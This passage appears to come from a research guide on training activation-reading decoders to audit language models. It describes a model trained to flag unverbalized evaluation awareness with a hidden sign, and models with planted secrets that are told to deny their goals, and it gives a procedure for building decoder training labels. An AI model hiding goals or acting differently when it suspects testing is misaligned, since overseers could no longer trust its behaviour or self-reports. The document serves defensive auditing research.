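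*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tries to provide a known answer against which to check a decoder. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign, §, in its response whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tested whether an oracle could predict the sign from earlier activations. The oracle's best setting had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.580 for the best setting with the oracle's training switched off. The untrained version scored only 0.362 at the setting chosen for the trained oracle, so comparing the two at that setting would exaggerate the gain from training. A developer who searches for the decoder's best layer and wording should do the same for the comparison model.

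A decoder can also infer this label from the text alone. On one benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The sign is also an imperfect measure of awareness. It tended to appear on the kinds of prompt that the original model had described as test questions, but not on those where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour. A decoder could therefore score badly partly because the sign misses some of the beliefs an auditor cares about.

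### Assembling a label mixture

The following procedure applies these tests to the choice of training labels. Experiments support many of its steps, but the complete procedure is untested.

1. List the questions that investigators will ask. For each one, look for a source of answers that could contradict the target's self-description. If there is none, treat the decoder's answers to that question only as leads.
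2. Use text prediction and questions about passages for most of the data, to teach the decoder to take in activations. Include text that the target wrote. Where possible, take these activations from a version of the target that predates any suspected quirk, because Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that oracles trained on a model with a quirk tend to miss it.
3. Add cases in which the true answer and the self-description come apart. These can include system prompts that assign a goal and order the model to deny it, behaviour measured before and after an edit to the prompt, and many models with different planted secrets. Include models that deny a goal truthfully. Use self-reports as labels only for questions about what the model will say.
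4. Run the text-only and question-only tests on the questions from step 3. Rewrite or remove the ones that a model can answer without activations. Some questions should have the label "the activations don't show this", for example when the activations come from an unrelated conversation.
5. Mix the tasks instead of training on them one after another. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that the decoder forgot tasks that were missing from the current stage, and recommends taking at least 10 per cent of the data at every stage from other tasks. Most of the gains on its benchmark appeared in the first tenth of training, so short runs are enough to compare mixtures.
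6. Hold back whole secrets and whole kinds of secret, since a decoder can memorise a secret from other examples of it. Hold back some methods of planting them too, along with the swap pairs, the disagreement cases and several question wordings. Whoever interprets the decoder's answers should not know the secret, as with the blinded investigator in *The Model Organism Lottery*. Keep one set of cases for a single final test, because repeatedly choosing the best layer or training run on the same cases inflates the score.
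7. Record the origin of every label:

| What to record | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Who or what determined the answer | Labels that depend on a self-report |
| The exact text the labeller saw | A self-description that the labeller accepted as fact |
| The model version that supplied the activations | A secret that was present throughout training |
| The decoder's starting weights | Answers the decoder already knew |
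| The layer and token positions | Answers that were readable from nearby words |
| When the answer became fixed | Conclusions the model reached only later |
| The results of the text-only and question-only tests | Questions that don't require activations |

With these records, a developer can retrain the decoder without one source of labels and see whether its answers on the disagreement cases change.
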